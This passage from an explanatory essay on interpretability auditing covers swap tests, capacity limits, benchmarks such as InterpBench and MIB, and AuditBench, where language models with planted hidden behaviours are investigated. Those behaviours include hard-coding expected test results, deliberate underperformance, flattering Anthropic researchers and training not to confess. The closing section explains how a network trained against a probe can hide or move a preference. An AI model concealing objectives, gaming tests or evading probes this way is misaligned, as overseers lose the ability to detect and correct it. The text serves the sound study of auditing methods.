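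In a swap test, such adaptation may also repair the fault the engineer is looking for. Keeping the joins small and training them on neutral data would limit this risk. On the grid, the engineer could train the joins to pass on positions and fruit names correctly, without using any reward.

A new objective may override an old one elsewhere in the network without removing it, so the engineer could also install a U that gives 0 for everything. If the agent still heads for apples, some other part contains a preference for them.

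### Limits on capacity

An engineer could make U too small to hold a map, instead of looking for one in it. Suppose 60 squares of the grid are open. Storing which of four directions leads to the apple takes 2 bits per square, or 120 bits in total, unless the routes follow a pattern that allows a shorter description. A U with 32 bits of storage can't contain an arbitrary set of routes, but it could still contain a rule such as "apples are usually in the north".

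Feng and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide whether a prompt could have contained the answers to a test. Researchers had optimised a 100-token prompt that raised a model's accuracy on about 1,300 multiple-choice questions to nearly 55%. Each question has four options, so each answer takes two bits, and supplying that share of the answers would take about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A 100-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits. The prompt could therefore have contained those answers, so the higher score doesn't prove that the model knew them. A ten-token prompt, which can carry only about 150 bits, would have ruled this out.

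Preferences take much less space than maps. Marking which of four fruits an agent avoids takes 4 bits. Any M large enough to hold the map can also hold that aversion, so the engineer can't exclude it by limiting M's size.

Small modules can hold complicated preferences when the rest of the network supplies the knowledge. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They put each behaviour into an adapter of rank 64, which changes a weight matrix by adding a sum of 64 simple matrices. For an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, the adapter needs about a million numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as the matrix itself. The adapter doesn't have to store what Russia's interests are, because the model's original weights already contain that information.

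### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can measure how often a test is wrong if they know where the content is. Tracr, a tool by Lindner and others, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the location of every step is known. But unlike in trained networks, most of the weights and activations are zero and no two features share neurons, so a method that works on these networks may fail on trained ones.

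In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make such networks more realistic by training new transformers to match the programs. They first used the interchange training of Geiger and colleagues, which swaps activations only in the parts of the network that the researcher has assigned to a step of the program. The assigned parts behaved correctly, but some unassigned parts also affected the answer, so the training had left some content outside its assigned parts.

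Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the answer when they swapped activations in an unassigned part. After this stricter training, the unassigned parts had little effect. Their collection contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The penalty covers only the inputs used in the task and allows an unassigned part to contribute a constant amount. However, the answers changed when Gupta and colleagues set unassigned parts to zero. They say this may mean that the intended structure isn't entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider this method unreliable.

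They then tested five methods of finding the connections that matter for a task on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which intervenes on the connections themselves, did much better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC result has about a 74% chance of beating a randomly chosen result from subnetwork probing. A method that estimates effects from gradients performed poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC. Earlier comparisons on circuits identified by hand hadn't shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

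These networks are very small, and each performs only one task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on five models and four tasks. The best method for locating a variable was to train a linear alignment map for it. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods did substantially better in a later competition on the same benchmark. A sufficiently complex map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task, so such gains need controls before they count as better localisation.

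### Audits of models with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden objective and others try to discover it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams identified an objective related to reward hacking in a 2025 game by Marks and others. In another game, by Taylor and others, investigators who could see only the models' outputs could not identify which models deliberately underperformed. Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator.

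The test used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two methods of teaching the behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Access to activations | Success rate |
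|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with prompts from a second model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the answer, with prompts from a second model | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Access to activations helped on some models. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents about a fictitious model called PRISM-4, whose role they then played, and the other half had learned from example conversations. Among the models trained on documents, tools that use activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group with weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points in the group with stronger training. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% in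 the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

The documents present the behaviour as a fact about PRISM-4, so they may have added a description of it to the world model, and the model may then act on that description when it plays PRISM-4. This would explain why completing raw text worked especially well on these models, with a success rate of up to 86.6%.

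The investigator failed to use some of the evidence that the tools displayed. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. However, on a model biased against AI regulation, the same tool raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

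These results measure how often an investigator misses a behaviour. They don't give a false-alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew there was one to find. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) distinguishes between detecting that a model has a misaligned objective, which a probe can do, and finding out what the objective is. An audit that does both still doesn't show which part of the network contains the objective, or whether it is a single objective that a search uses.

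Planted content may be easier to find than content that develops during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models learned the behaviours in brief, narrow training, and cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. An objective that formed together with the world model and the search could be more spread out. But their models were also explicitly trained to conceal the behaviour, and a model that acquired its objective during ordinary training might not be. The measured error rates therefore can't simply be applied to other models.

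### A complete check on the grid agent

An invented example, with invented numbers, shows how the tests could work together. A grid has 60 open squares, four of which have a fruit tree on them, one each of apple, pear, plum and cherry. The world model, M, receives a square and a move, and returns the landing square and any fruit on it. The objective, U, receives the starting square, the landing square and any fruit, and returns a score for the current goal. The optimisation procedure, S, receives only M's predictions and U's scores. The engineer trains all three modules together, with apples, pears and plums as goals in turn, but never cherries.

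The engineer then uses linear alignment maps to propose where M holds the landing square and fruit, where U holds the score of each fruit, and where S holds its best plan so far. Exchanging these activations between runs has the predicted effect in 97% of cases. This supports the proposed locations but doesn't exclude other content in the same modules. To find out what the tests would miss, the engineer builds four more agents, each with one planted fault:

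- **Blocked cherries:** M predicts that the cherry square is a wall.
- **Missing plans:** S never proposes a step onto the cherry square.
- **Stored routes:** U adds bonuses that point along the routes to the three training fruits, and S looks only one move ahead.
- **Hidden search:** M works out the routes to the three training fruits and returns "no movement" for every other move.

For the swap tests, the engineer installs a hand-written U that gives 1 for a cherry and 0 for everything else. In one further test, they also replace M with a program that contains the exact rules. In another, they instead replace S with a program that searches complete plans. The table gives the share of rounds in which the agent reaches its target.

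| Agent | Training goals | Cherries | Cherries, exact M | Cherries, exact S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 98% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Blocked cherries | 98% | 3% | 98% | 3% |
| Missing plans | 98% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Stored routes | 98% | 9% | 9% | 98% |
| Hidden search | 98% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

All five agents look the same on the training goals. Swapping in the cherry objective exposes every faulty agent, and the other two swaps show whether the remaining problem is in M or S. For the agent with stored routes, those two swaps point to S, although the misplaced content was in the old U. The engineer can discover this by installing a U that rewards apples without any bonuses. With that U, the agent with missing plans still reaches the apple in 98% of rounds, but the agent with stored routes reaches it in only 9%.

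If the stored-routes agent had an S that searched complete plans, the bonuses would cancel out and the agent would pass every swap. The engineer would then have to query U directly and notice that it gives different scores to moves between bare squares.

The results of three other tests follow. For the probe, the engineer tries to read the next step towards the apple from each agent's M and U, and subtracts the accuracy for random directions. For the ablation, they replace S with a random choice among the moves that M predicts will work, and count the rounds that end at a fruit within 30 moves. For the relearning test, they combine the suspect module with untrained versions of the other two and count the steps needed to learn to fetch apples. They use the sound agent's modules for comparison.

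| Agent | Highest probe selectivity | Rounds ending at a fruit without S (at the cherry) | Steps to learn apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 points | 20% (5%) | 1,000 |
| Blocked cherries | 10 points | 16% (0%) | 990 |
| Missing plans | 10 points | 20% (5%) | 1,010 |
| Stored routes | 62 points, in U | 20% (5%) | 400 |
| Hidden search | 64 points, in M | 45% (0%) | 300 |

The probe and the relearning test detect the stored routes and the hidden search, but miss both aversions to cherries. Ablation distinguishes the two faults in M, since only the hidden search still leads the agent to training fruits when S is off. Ablation misses the faults in S and U because it bypasses both modules. Only the swaps detect the missing plans.

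The engineer could also look for the aversion itself by training a probe to predict from M's activations whether the agent avoids the fruit on a square. This probe is right every time, even for the sound agent, because M has to represent the kind of fruit and a probe can learn any labelling of four kinds. The probe does equally well when the kinds are labelled at random, so its selectivity is zero and its perfect score is no evidence of misplaced content.

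A capacity limit excludes only the stored routes. They take up to 360 bits for three goals, so a 32-bit U can't hold them. The aversion to cherries takes only 4 bits, so it would still fit in M or S. Limiting M's computation might stop it from searching during use, but M could still store the finished routes.

### Why absence remains hard to show

The check works because the engineer thought of cherries. An agent could have a similar fault for a rare fruit that never came up in training or testing, and it would still pass every test. AuditBench contains a realistic case, a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that use activations helped. When the model had to write the users' messages itself, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.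 With this method, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Content can also be spread so thinly that removing any one part has almost no effect. Suppose a preference raises the log-odds of a choice from 0 to 4 through 100 equal contributions in different parts of the network. The agent then makes that choice with probability 0.982. Removing one contribution lowers this to 0.981, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. Removing all of them lowers it to 0.5. Testing larger groups would help, but there are too many groups to try them all.

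Probes may detect thinly spread content without showing how little of it each place contains. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that speech sounds could be read from the top layers of a model trained to identify speakers, although they accounted for a negligible share of the variation in its activations. A share that small might be enough to encode a preference, though it might also be harmless.

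A more powerful probe would find more in M, but what it finds is not necessarily misplaced. If M preserves the whole picture of the grid, a strong enough probe can compute the best route to the apple from M's activations, even when M never computes it. A reasonable compromise is to use a probe about as powerful as the module that receives M's output, and to repeat the test before installing a stronger S.

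Finally, a network trained against a test may learn to pass it while keeping the content the test was meant to detect. If an engineer penalises a network whenever a probe finds a preference in M, training can lower the penalty by removing the preference, moving it elsewhere or encoding it in a form that the probe can't read. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model learned to match an oracle's outputs while keeping its Korean, and the models in AuditBench were harder to audit after stronger training against confession. The stricter training in InterpBench shows that a penalty can also improve the actual structure, but Gupta and colleagues needed other kinds of ablation to check this.

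An engineer can keep some tests out of training and use them only on the finished network. But if the network fails and the engineer retrains until a version passes, the reserved tests have also been used to select the network.
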